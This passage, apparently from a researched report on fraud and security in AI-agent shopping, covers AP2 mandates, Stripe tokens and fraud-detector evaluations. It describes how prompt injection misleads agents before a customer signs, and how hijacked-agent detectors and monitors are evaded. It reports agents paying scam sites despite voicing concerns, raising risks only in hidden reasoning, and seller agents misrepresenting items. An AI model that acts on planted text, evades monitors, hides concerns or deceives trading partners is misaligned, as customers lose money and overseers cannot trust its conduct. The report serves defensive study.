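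Signatures could also let shops track customers. Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to one person, since every site could use such a key to recognise her. A key shared by all of an operator's customers avoids this, but it also prevents sites from telling which customer is a thief. Pseudonyms are a compromise, but customers must trust the operator with the list that links each pseudonym to a person.

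A rule that agents must sign wouldn't stop fraudsters from leaving theirs unsigned, as Wang and colleagues note about all voluntary schemes. It could still help indirectly, by making fraud a larger share of the unsigned automated sessions. Suppose a shop's detector flags 1,000 unsigned sessions as automated, 900 from honest agents and 100 from fraudsters. If the honest agents start signing 800 of theirs, 200 unsigned sessions remain and half of them are fraudulent, up from a tenth.

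Meunier and Major say that a site can learn nothing about a visitor from a missing signature. That is true of an ordinary request, which may well come from a person, but less true once other signals show automation and most honest agents sign. The 100 honest sessions still unsigned in the example would then face more suspicion than before, though they might come from people who use a homemade agent or don't want the shop to know they use an agent at all. Fraudsters could leave the unsigned group by paying for a subscription to an agent that signs.

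## Stated conditions: limits the user signs in advance

An operator's signature identifies the company behind an agent, but the shop still can't tell what the customer asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the customer sign her conditions before the agent starts shopping. These conditions form a mandate, a machine-readable statement of what the agent may buy or pay. The shop and the payment companies can then check an order against the mandate automatically.

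The names of the mandates have changed since Google announced AP2 in September 2025. At first, an intent mandate recorded the customer's request, a cart mandate recorded her approval of the final basket, and a third mandate covered the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, has a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Either can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't put together yet, or closed, authorising one particular basket.

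Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains that version 0.2 also added payments while the customer is away, such as buying tickets the moment they go on sale. The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that develops open standards, including ones for secure logins. It is drawing on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent to write its own specifications for purchases by agents (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

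### Who checks and who signs

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the goods, fills the basket and carries out the purchase.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows the customer what she is about to authorise and obtains her approval. No language model may run it.
- The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
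- The merchant offers the basket and checks that the agent may buy those goods.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the shop.

One company can play several or all five of these roles. A language model may handle messages for the shop or the wallet, but ordinary code has to do the checking.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two ways of signing a mandate. A bank or another issuer can give the customer a digital credential, which signs the mandate once she approves it. Or the agent's company can show her the conditions on its own screen, then sign with its own key.

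The choice affects how hard it is to forge her consent. If her bank has put the credential on her phone, a thief who has bought her card number also needs the phone, or has to trick the bank into issuing another credential. If the agent's company signs, the thief may only need to open an account there with the stolen card. The shop then depends on how carefully the company checks new customers, and a dishonest company could sign conditions that no customer has seen.

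### Running shoes for at most $120

Suppose a customer tells her agent at 9:00 on Monday to buy running shoes in her size from RunShop, an invented shop. She will pay at most $120, and the agent has two days. The agent finds two suitable pairs and turns her request into conditions, which look like this in simplified form:

```
Open checkout mandate
  Shop:       RunShop
  Items:      one of RUN-BLUE-9 or RUN-GREY-9
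  Agent key:  A7f2...
  Expires:    Wednesday 09:00

Open payment mandate
  Amount:     at most 12000 US cents
  Payee:      RunShop
  Reference:  hash of the open checkout mandate
  Agent key:  A7f2...
  Expires:    Wednesday 09:00
```

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the rest of the purchase, which for these shoes would go as follows:

1. The trusted surface shows the customer both open mandates. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and can then leave.
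2. On Tuesday the agent puts the blue pair in a basket at $110. RunShop signs the basket, and software computes a hash of the signed version, say C41e.
3. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this basket. It puts C41e in both and signs them with the key that the open mandates name.
4. The credential provider checks the open and closed payment mandates and releases a payment token.
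5. RunShop checks the open and closed checkout mandates and starts the payment. Its processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.
6. RunShop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the customer is present when the basket is ready, she approves the closed mandates herself and the open ones aren't needed.

The hash C41e ties both closed mandates to the basket that RunShop signed. If RunShop raises the price to $115, the new basket has a different hash and neither mandate matches it. For the same reason, somebody who copies the closed payment mandate can't use it to buy a laptop. Copying the open mandates doesn't help either, because only the agent's key can produce closed mandates from them.

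AP2 puts the price limit in the payment mandate and the list of items in the checkout mandate, so RunShop doesn't need to see the $120 limit before it sets its price. This avoids one of the problems with giving shops the operator's log. AP2 can also hide parts of a list behind hashes. If the customer had allowed three shops, the agent would show RunShop only the shop's own entry.

A disadvantage of the split is that only the shop checks the items at the time of sale, because the payment companies see a hash of the basket and not its contents. The shop profits if the order goes through, and a dishonest shop could skip the check. The customer could expose this in a dispute, because the shop's signature is on the basket.

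### Which orders the checks stop

| Order | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue pair, $110, Tuesday | Accepted | Every check passes |
| Blue pair, $135, Tuesday | Refused | The credential provider compares the payment with the limit |
| Blue pair, $110, Thursday | Refused | The open mandates have expired |
| A second blue pair, $110, Tuesday, using the same open mandates | May go through | The agent's software should stop it, and the payment companies may |
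| Hiking boots, $110, not on the list | Refused | RunShop compares the product with the list |
| Children's shoes, $110, which the agent put on the list by mistake | Accepted | No check catches it |

The price limit is simple to enforce, but it applies to the whole payment. A $115 pair of shoes with $8 delivery comes to $123, so the credential provider would refuse the payment even if the customer had meant the $120 limit to cover only the shoes.

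Developers also need to be careful with units. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition uses 100.50. The example of a total budget uses 1000.00, apparently in dollars. If an agent writes the $120 limit for the shoes as 120 and the credential provider reads it as cents, the limit becomes $1.20 and every legitimate order fails. If an agent writes a $120 budget as 12000 and the provider reads it as dollars, the budget becomes $12,000.

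The second pair of shoes is harder to stop because the order looks valid when checked alone. It has its own signed basket and hash, the price is within the limit, and the right key has signed it. To refuse it, somebody needs a record of the first order. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* gives this duty to the shopping agent, which mustn't approve another basket under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Credential providers, card networks and processors "may" reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

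This seems backwards, since AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that ordinary code should control the agent's key and check each closed mandate before signing it. That would stop a confused or misled model, but not a dishonest operator. A credential provider that kept its own record of used mandates could stop both. Without that record, ten $120 orders under the same $120 mandate could cost the customer $1,200.

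AP2 has conditions for repeat purchases, such as one purchase a month up to a total budget. The payment companies have to keep a running count of purchases and spending to check these conditions.

### What counts as the right item

RunShop refuses the hiking boots because their product ID isn't on the list. The condition in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* matches products by exact ID, which can include the size, as in the specification's example of a gold trainer in a women's 9. The customer's agent has to choose the acceptable pairs in advance, because she can't sign for "running shoes" in general. If RunShop adds a green pair after she signs, the agent can't buy it without going back to her.

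The shop must match each item in the basket to its own entry in the customer's list, with no items or entries left over, so adding a gift card would make the order fail. Matching takes care when entries overlap. Suppose she wants one pair that may be blue or grey and another that must be blue, and the basket contains one of each colour. A program that matches the blue pair to the first entry has only the grey pair left for the second and wrongly refuses the order.

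AP2 suggests solving this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of how much can pass through a network of connections with limited capacity. Each entry in the list connects to the basket items that would satisfy it. The order passes if the maximum flow equals both the number of items she asked for and the number in the basket. Here all three numbers are 2.

The list of items is optional. A customer who doesn't know which shoes she wants could sign limits on only the shop and the price, but a misled agent could then spend up to $120 on anything RunShop sells.

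None of the conditions that AP2 defines covers the delivery address. If an attacker gets the agent to send the right shoes to the wrong house, the order still satisfies every condition the customer signed. Developers could define a new condition for the address, which would be an obvious addition. But AP2 requires shops to treat unrecognised conditions as failed, so shops that hadn't adopted the new one would refuse the order. They could still ask the customer to come back and approve the basket herself, which might be reasonable for an unfamiliar address.

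### Stripe's simpler token

Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens set some of the same limits with a simpler mechanism. A token lets a shop charge a customer's saved payment method without receiving the card number. It specifies which seller may use it, the maximum amount and when it expires. Stripe can also attach risk signals, such as its estimate of how likely the card is to be stolen.

For the running shoes, the token would specify RunShop, $120 and Wednesday at 9:00. It would stop the $135 order and the Thursday order but not the hiking boots, because it limits the payment and not the goods. Stripe can prevent reuse more easily than a typical AP2 shop because it handles the token each time and can keep one record.

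A Shared Payment Token also doesn't contain the customer's signature. In a dispute, it shows what the agent's company told Stripe to allow, so the company would need other evidence that the customer had agreed. An AP2 mandate signed with her own credential is better evidence of consent.

Stripe's risk signals may be more useful than signed conditions against a stolen card, because a thief can sign sensible conditions too. AP2's payment mandate has an optional field for risk data that the trusted surface collects. The two approaches can be used together, since AP2 works with any means of payment.

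### A genuine signature on the wrong request

The customer signs conditions that her agent has written. If a web page has misled the agent, the conditions may already be wrong when they reach the trusted surface. They might list an inferior pair of shoes, or a shop with a similar name to the one she wanted. Her approval is real and the signature is valid, but every later check compares the order with the wrong conditions.

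She has a chance to notice, because AP2 requires the agent to state its interpretation of her request before she approves. But she may not remember the shop's exact web address, and a product ID means little to her. If she is going to be away, she also has to approve the conditions before the final basket exists.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Beyond the Mandate*, the most thorough security analysis of AP2 version 0.2 so far. They listed 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol and rated eight of them high in at least one. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight there. They conclude that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if somebody had already manipulated the information the agent relied on.

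The signatures protect the mandates and receipts from later changes, as long as the keys stay secret and everyone carries out the required checks. They don't protect the product descriptions, search results and messages that the agent reads before it writes the conditions. AP2 also leaves important choices to the companies that deploy it, such as whether the customer's agent and the shop's agent rely on the same outside server for their tools. Aviv and colleagues found more ways to influence a purchase when the two agents shared a server.

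The "high" ratings are less precise than they look. Each is the average of a conventional severity score and a score for features of AI agents, multiplied by 0.97. Misleading the agent before the customer signs scores 8.3 for severity and 6.5 for agent features, which gives a rating of 7.2. Ratings of 7.0 or more count as high. The agent score is the sum of ten factors that can each be 0, 0.5 or 1, and lowering one of them by half a point would bring the rating down to 6.9, or medium. The ratings are also for systems with no added defences, so they don't predict how often such attacks would succeed at a well-run company.

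AP2 deals with misled agents by limiting the damage they can do. Its security guidance describes preventing prompt injection as infeasible and relies on the customer's conditions to bound the worst case. In the earlier forging-cost test, a price limit lowers the attacker's gain, G. If the attacker can resell $120 shoes for half price, G is at most $60 per order. That will deter an attacker who has to spend $100 on each victim, but one misleading page may reach thousands of agents for very little per order.

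A mandate could also make things worse for a customer whose agent was misled. AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to serve as evidence of what each party saw, but the rules for settling disputes are left to others. A bank might take the customer's signature as proof that she wanted the shoes. The bank should treat the signature as proof only that she approved the conditions, and investigate how the agent came to choose the shoes.

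### Checking a mandate when the agent uses it

An agent that retries payments or works on several tasks at once might submit the same mandate twice, even without an attacker. In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) studied this problem and added a checker between the agent and the shop or payment company.

The checker runs two more checks besides the usual ones for signature and expiry. It hashes details such as the task, agent, shop and permitted action, and compares the result with a hash in the signed mandate. It also rejects the request if its single-use code has already been used. It looks up and records the code in one operation, so two copies of a request that arrive at the same moment can't both get through.

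In simulations, the checker stopped all the misuse, while a version that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. The full checker took about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions a second. In one test of 5,000 requests, it rejected no legitimate ones.

The contrast between 0% and 100% is weak evidence of how much fraud the checker would prevent in practice, because the simpler version could not detect the misuse in the test and the new checks were designed to detect it. The study also dates from February 2026, before version 0.2 tied each payment to one basket and payee. Its argument for a single-use check still applies, because version 0.2 leaves that check optional for the payment companies. The timing result is also useful, since a delay of 3.8 milliseconds is negligible for a shopper.

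Lan and colleagues keep the record of used codes small by deleting each code when it expires. That works well for mandates that last minutes. If every payment used a two-day mandate like the one for the shoes, a service handling 10,000 payments a second would have to store about 1.7 billion codes. A payment network could probably manage that, but the size of the record is another reason to follow AP2's advice and set the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. The mandates in AP2's examples last an hour.

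None of these checks would have stopped the purchase of the children's shoes, because they confirm only that an agent uses a mandate once and in the right place, regardless of what the mandate allows.

### The banks' call for a complete record

In September 2026, six banks called for AI shopping transactions to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority she granted, and what happened before and after payment (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026). They also warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, 2026).

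AP2 would supply the middle of that record. For the running shoes, the open mandates show the authority the customer granted, and the closed mandates and receipts show the purchase. Her original request is in the operator's log, if anywhere, and only the shop or courier knows whether the shoes arrived. The missing request is the more serious gap, because an investigator needs it to tell whether the agent misunderstood her or was misled.

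Adding a hash of the customer's instruction to the open mandate could close the gap. The shop wouldn't see her words, but she could reveal them in a dispute and an investigator could confirm that nobody had changed them. The trusted surface would have to show her the instruction beside the conditions, or a dishonest operator could hash a different one.

Privacy is a strong objection to sending the full record with every transaction, because the bank would learn what its customers buy and what they tell their agents. AP2 is designed to keep the contents of the basket from the payment companies and to join the two mandates only if there is a dispute. As with operators' logs, the parties could keep most of the record to themselves until a dispute, and the payment could carry only the hash that links the record's parts. AP2's specification describes an automatic way to retrieve the checkout mandate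 as valuable but doesn't provide one.

The cost would come more from changing shops' systems than from computing. A shop has to sign baskets, check mandates and store them in their original form, because even reformatting them changes the hash. It can pay its processor to do some of this. Suppose the work costs 2 cents per order, and one order in 500 leads to a dispute that costs $30. If the record settled every dispute at no further cost, it would save 6 cents per order. With a third as many disputes, the shop would only break even. Some agents make payments of less than a cent, and for these the record would cost more than the purchase.

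According to Revell, the banks also worry that shopping agents will outpace consumer protections and industry standards. That concern is reasonable, because Muse can already pay at ordinary checkouts, while in August 2026 Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2. Requiring a full record now would therefore exclude most honest agents, but waiting for the standards would leave their purchases without one.

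An agent may not have to use AP2 even where it is available. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* explains that mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them, so a fraudster could choose a platform that doesn't. The shop could respond by accepting cheap orders without a mandate and asking for the customer's direct approval on expensive ones. This would give honest agents a reason to adopt mandates without shutting out agents that haven't.

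## Simulated fraud through authorised agents

An order can satisfy every condition in a signed mandate and still be fraudulent, so a bank or shop would have to detect the fraud from other data. Public records of real agent purchases with reliable fraud labels are scarce. Researchers therefore simulate the agents, the attacks or both.

### Adding agent data to a fraud model

Ogunsusi (2026) tested a system called ACAGS in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*. The study started from a public file of 1,296,675 card payments simulated by a program called Sparkov, 7,506 of them fraudulent. *Fraud is Not Just Rarity* (2025) describes the full dataset as two years of simulated purchases by 1,000 customers from 800 merchants. Ogunsusi's study used no data from American Express, where Ogunsusi manages fraud risk.

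Ogunsusi then assigned 1,422 invented agents to the customers. Each agent had an identity score, a trust score, a spending limit and a permitted scope. The fraud model also received the ratio of each purchase to the agent's limit, which would be 0.7 for £140 boots bought under a £200 limit. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Data the model used | F1 for fraud | Area under precision-recall curve |
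|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transaction data | 52.1% | 0.528 |
| Plus the customer's past behaviour | 67.5% | 0.746 |
| Plus agent data | 69.5% | 0.772 |

Most of the improvement came from the customer's past behaviour, such as usual spending and the time since the last purchase. Agent data added only two points. That gain was consistent across runs, but it can only reflect how Ogunsusi assigned the agent data, because no agents took part in the original payments. In a separate comparison in the paper, the same type of model as the baseline scored 78.6%, higher than any score in the table, and Ogunsusi doesn't explain the difference.

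ACAGS combines the model's risk estimate with rules about the agent, then approves a payment, rejects it or sends it to a reviewer. Ogunsusi tested it on five kinds of simulated attack, with 12,317 attack payments in all.

| Simulated attack | Detected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 99.77% | 97.79% reviewed |
| Impersonation of a trusted agent | 99.73% | 83.46% reviewed, 16.15% rejected |
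| Malicious delegation (abuse of delegated spending authority) | 100% | All rejected |
| Scope violation | 100% | All rejected |
| Compromised agent | 72.27% | 72.52% reviewed, 27.29% approved |

ACAGS stopped or questioned 1.03% of legitimate payments and approved 34.91% of fraudulent ones. The frauds it approved averaged about $270, compared with $690 for those it caught, so a fraudster who noticed this could make smaller purchases to avoid being caught.

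The reported false-alarm rate for ACAGS may be higher than the true rate. The paper's percentages add up only if about 0.58% of payments count as fraudulent, which is the share in the original file. But simulated attacks made up about 0.95% of payments, so some of the "legitimate" payments that ACAGS stopped were probably attacks.

### How a simulation can flatter a detector

The perfect scores for scope violations and malicious delegation are weak evidence of how well fraud can be detected. The simulation gives an agent a scope and generates a payment outside it, and a rule then compares the payment with the scope, so missing a violation would be a programming error. Srivastava and Paul say the two perfect scores in their own benchmark likewise measure "conformance rather than inference".

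The near-perfect scores may have a similar cause. If an author gives genuine agents identity scores above 0.7 and impersonators scores below 0.4, any threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 separates them perfectly, but only because the author left that gap. A real impersonator who had stolen an operator's signing key might get the same identity score as the genuine agent.

Srivastava and Paul deliberately made honest and fraudulent behaviour overlap. In their simulated traffic, 14.6% of honest purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price, while dishonest sellers charged between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quote. Their system caught only 3% of the overcharging and did no better than chance on eight of the twenty types of fraud. They also checked that irrelevant features, such as session length, couldn't reveal the fraud.

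The same people wrote the attacks and the detector in this benchmark too, and each type had only about 30 test sessions. Even so, the low scores are more believable than ACAGS's high ones.

These problems are common in security research. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from leading venues for ten kinds of mistake, including unrepresentative data and accidental clues that separate the classes, and found at least three in every paper.

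*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports an extreme case of accidental clues in AgentDojo, a set of recorded agent runs. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of compromised runs and in no harmless ones. A text-based detector trained on AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.996. When trained on a different benchmark and tested on AgentDojo, it scored 0.52, about the same as guessing.

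Synthetic data can be unrealistic even when the program generating it learns from real payments. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (Sajja, 2026) tested four programs that learn from real records and generate similar ones. Three of them generate each row separately, so they can't reproduce a ring of accounts that share a device. This would be a serious gap in data about agents, since thousands of honest customers may share one machine profile. A hand-written simulator includes shared devices only if its author thinks to add them.

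### Why compromised agents are harder to detect

An attacker who takes over a genuine agent also gets its identity score, trust score and spending limit. Only the purchase can reveal the attack, and the attacker can choose an ordinary one. ACAGS approved more than a quarter of the payments from these attacks, even though the simulated attackers didn't adapt to it.

Compromised agents are probably rare, which makes the alerts less useful. If one payment in 1,000 came from a compromised agent, a million payments would include 1,000 compromised ones. ACAGS would stop or question about 727 of these and, at its reported false-alarm rate, about 10,300 honest payments, so only about one alert in fifteen would be correct.

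*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), which concerns agents on supercomputers, argues that an agent's actions should be judged by the task the user delegated, not by the account. The agent's operator knows that task, but a bank usually doesn't. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that has a language model compare the user's request with the agent's actions and judge whether the latest action serves a different goal. It had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo without training on those runs. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only about 10% of its alerts would be correct with Llama 3.3 as the model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32% would be correct on AgentDojo but only 5% on the study's other benchmark.

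Attackers can also evade a detector by manipulating the features it uses. One of the simpler detectors in the study relied heavily on the length of the text that an agent's tools returned. Its recall fell from 77% to 3% when the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text.

### Honest agents on fraudulent websites

An agent can follow its customer's instructions and still pay a fraudster. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops and investment schemes, along with 53 legitimate websites. The researchers ran the sites locally, so no money changed hands. Every scam site showed a warning sign before the agent's final action, such as a payment. The researchers had to add this sign to about half of the scam sites, partly because some real scams become apparent only after the victim has paid.

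An agent counted as deceived if it took the final action. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest deception rate at 11%, followed by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash at 18%, Kimi K3 at 23%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 26% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 35%. All six completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so the lower deception rates didn't come from a general failure to finish tasks.

These rates apply to agents already on a scam site and don't measure how often agents would reach one. They may also understate the danger from a competent fraudster. About half of the scam sites deceived none of the six models, but 13 deceived all of them, and a fraudster could copy those 13.

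The agents went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Even after raising a concern, they went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23%), compared with 3 of 360 episodes involving login details, card details or wallet access (under 1%).

In one episode, an agent booking a rental questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, then paid it. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the customer's request as their reason. Some treated the customer's spending limit as approval for unexpected fees, although a customer who sets a $500 limit presumably doesn't mean to approve every charge below it.

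When Wu and colleagues asked the agents directly whether a site was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. Adding one sentence telling the agent to check for scams before paying or sharing details reduced deception on payment tasks from 34% to 2% across three models. Completion of legitimate tasks fell by three percentage points. That seems a good trade for an agent company, although nobody had designed the scam sites to defeat the warning.

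### A valid agent, a valid customer and a payment within limits

In the rental example, the customer's bank would see a genuine customer, a genuine agent and a $150 payment below her limit. All of ACAGS's agent data would look normal and be accurate. Better measurements of the agent wouldn't help, because the problem is the person receiving the money.

A signed mandate wouldn't help if something had misled the agent before the customer approved the mandate, as *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) found with Google's payment protocol.

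The bank would have to investigate the recipient, for example by checking the account's age and whether earlier payers had complained. Srivastava and Paul also consider the seller's history the largest unused source of evidence. Agents might make some scams easier to spot, because a site that deceives one copy of a model may deceive many. A new account that suddenly received hundreds of payments from agents would be worth checking, though a newly popular honest shop could look the same.

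The agent's operator has evidence that the bank lacks. In 220 of the 492 episodes in which an agent was deceived, the agent had first mentioned a specific risk, so pausing the payment at that point would have prevented 45% of the deceptions. In 164 of the 220, however, the concern appeared only in the agent's reasoning, and an operator that monitored only its visible responses would have missed it. Wu and colleagues don't report how often such pauses would interrupt honest purchases.

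A monitor like AlignmentCheck might not flag the rental payment, because the customer asked the agent to book the rental. If the bank later labels the payment as fraud without recording that the recipient was responsible, its next fraud model may learn to treat honest customers' agents as suspicious.

### Shared records of agent transactions

One clear advantage of simulations over bank records is that researchers can know what really happened. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, simulated a second-hand marketplace with 100 agents and released records covering 357,608 model calls. The simulator tracked each item's owner and condition.

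Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals ended with both sides confirming completion even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. When the researchers told the sellers to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%. A fraud model that treated every completed deal as honest would learn from many false labels.

An agent's mistakes can also be missing from a record of the final order. *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested buying and selling agents in a simulated market that records each decision and its effect. Of 861 runs that lost marks, 99 reached the same final state as a run with full marks.

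Records of real agent payments are also available, but they lack reliable labels. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, analysed 136.7 million payments on one blockchain through x402, a protocol for software to pay for data and services. They classified 21.2% as fictitious because the money returned to the same wallet or circulated within a closed group. Another 63.8% stayed within groups of linked wallets. A detector trained on these records to recognise normal agent behaviour would mostly learn how operators move money among their own wallets.

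Automation, identical amounts and regular timing used to help investigators find fake trading, but legitimate agents show the same signs. Ling and colleagues relied mainly on whether money reached somebody outside the payer's group. That test wouldn't catch a scam shop, because the victim's money reaches somebody outside the victim's group.

### What a convincing test would contain

Someone other than the detector's developer should write the attacks, and the developer should set the thresholds before seeing those attacks. The attackers should be able to see which payments get through and change their methods, within a reported budget. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations use a fixed attack and omit false alarms. *FraudBench* (2026) uses adaptive fraud, but it tests whether a bank's own customer-service agent handles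 requests safely, not whether a bank can detect a customer's compromised agent.

The simulated honest payments matter as much as the attacks, and should include cases where an agent changes a delivery address, retries a failed payment or buys an unusual gift because the customer asked it to. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, one detector's precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many harmless sessions resembled attacks.

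The test should also hold out entire agent products and types of attack. It should compare the full system with simple rules and with a model that uses only payment history. Ogunsusi made part of the second comparison but didn't report how the rules would perform alone. For deceived agents, the researchers would need to ask customers what they wanted and check what arrived.

Such a test would need real agent traffic but not necessarily real victims, because a bank could stage attacks on volunteers' accounts and mix them with ordinary agent payments. Measuring a detection rate of about 72% to within five percentage points requires roughly 310 attacks. If one payment in 1,000 came from a compromised agent, the bank would have to wait for about 310,000 payments to get that many real attacks, and investigators would still have to identify the attacks among them.
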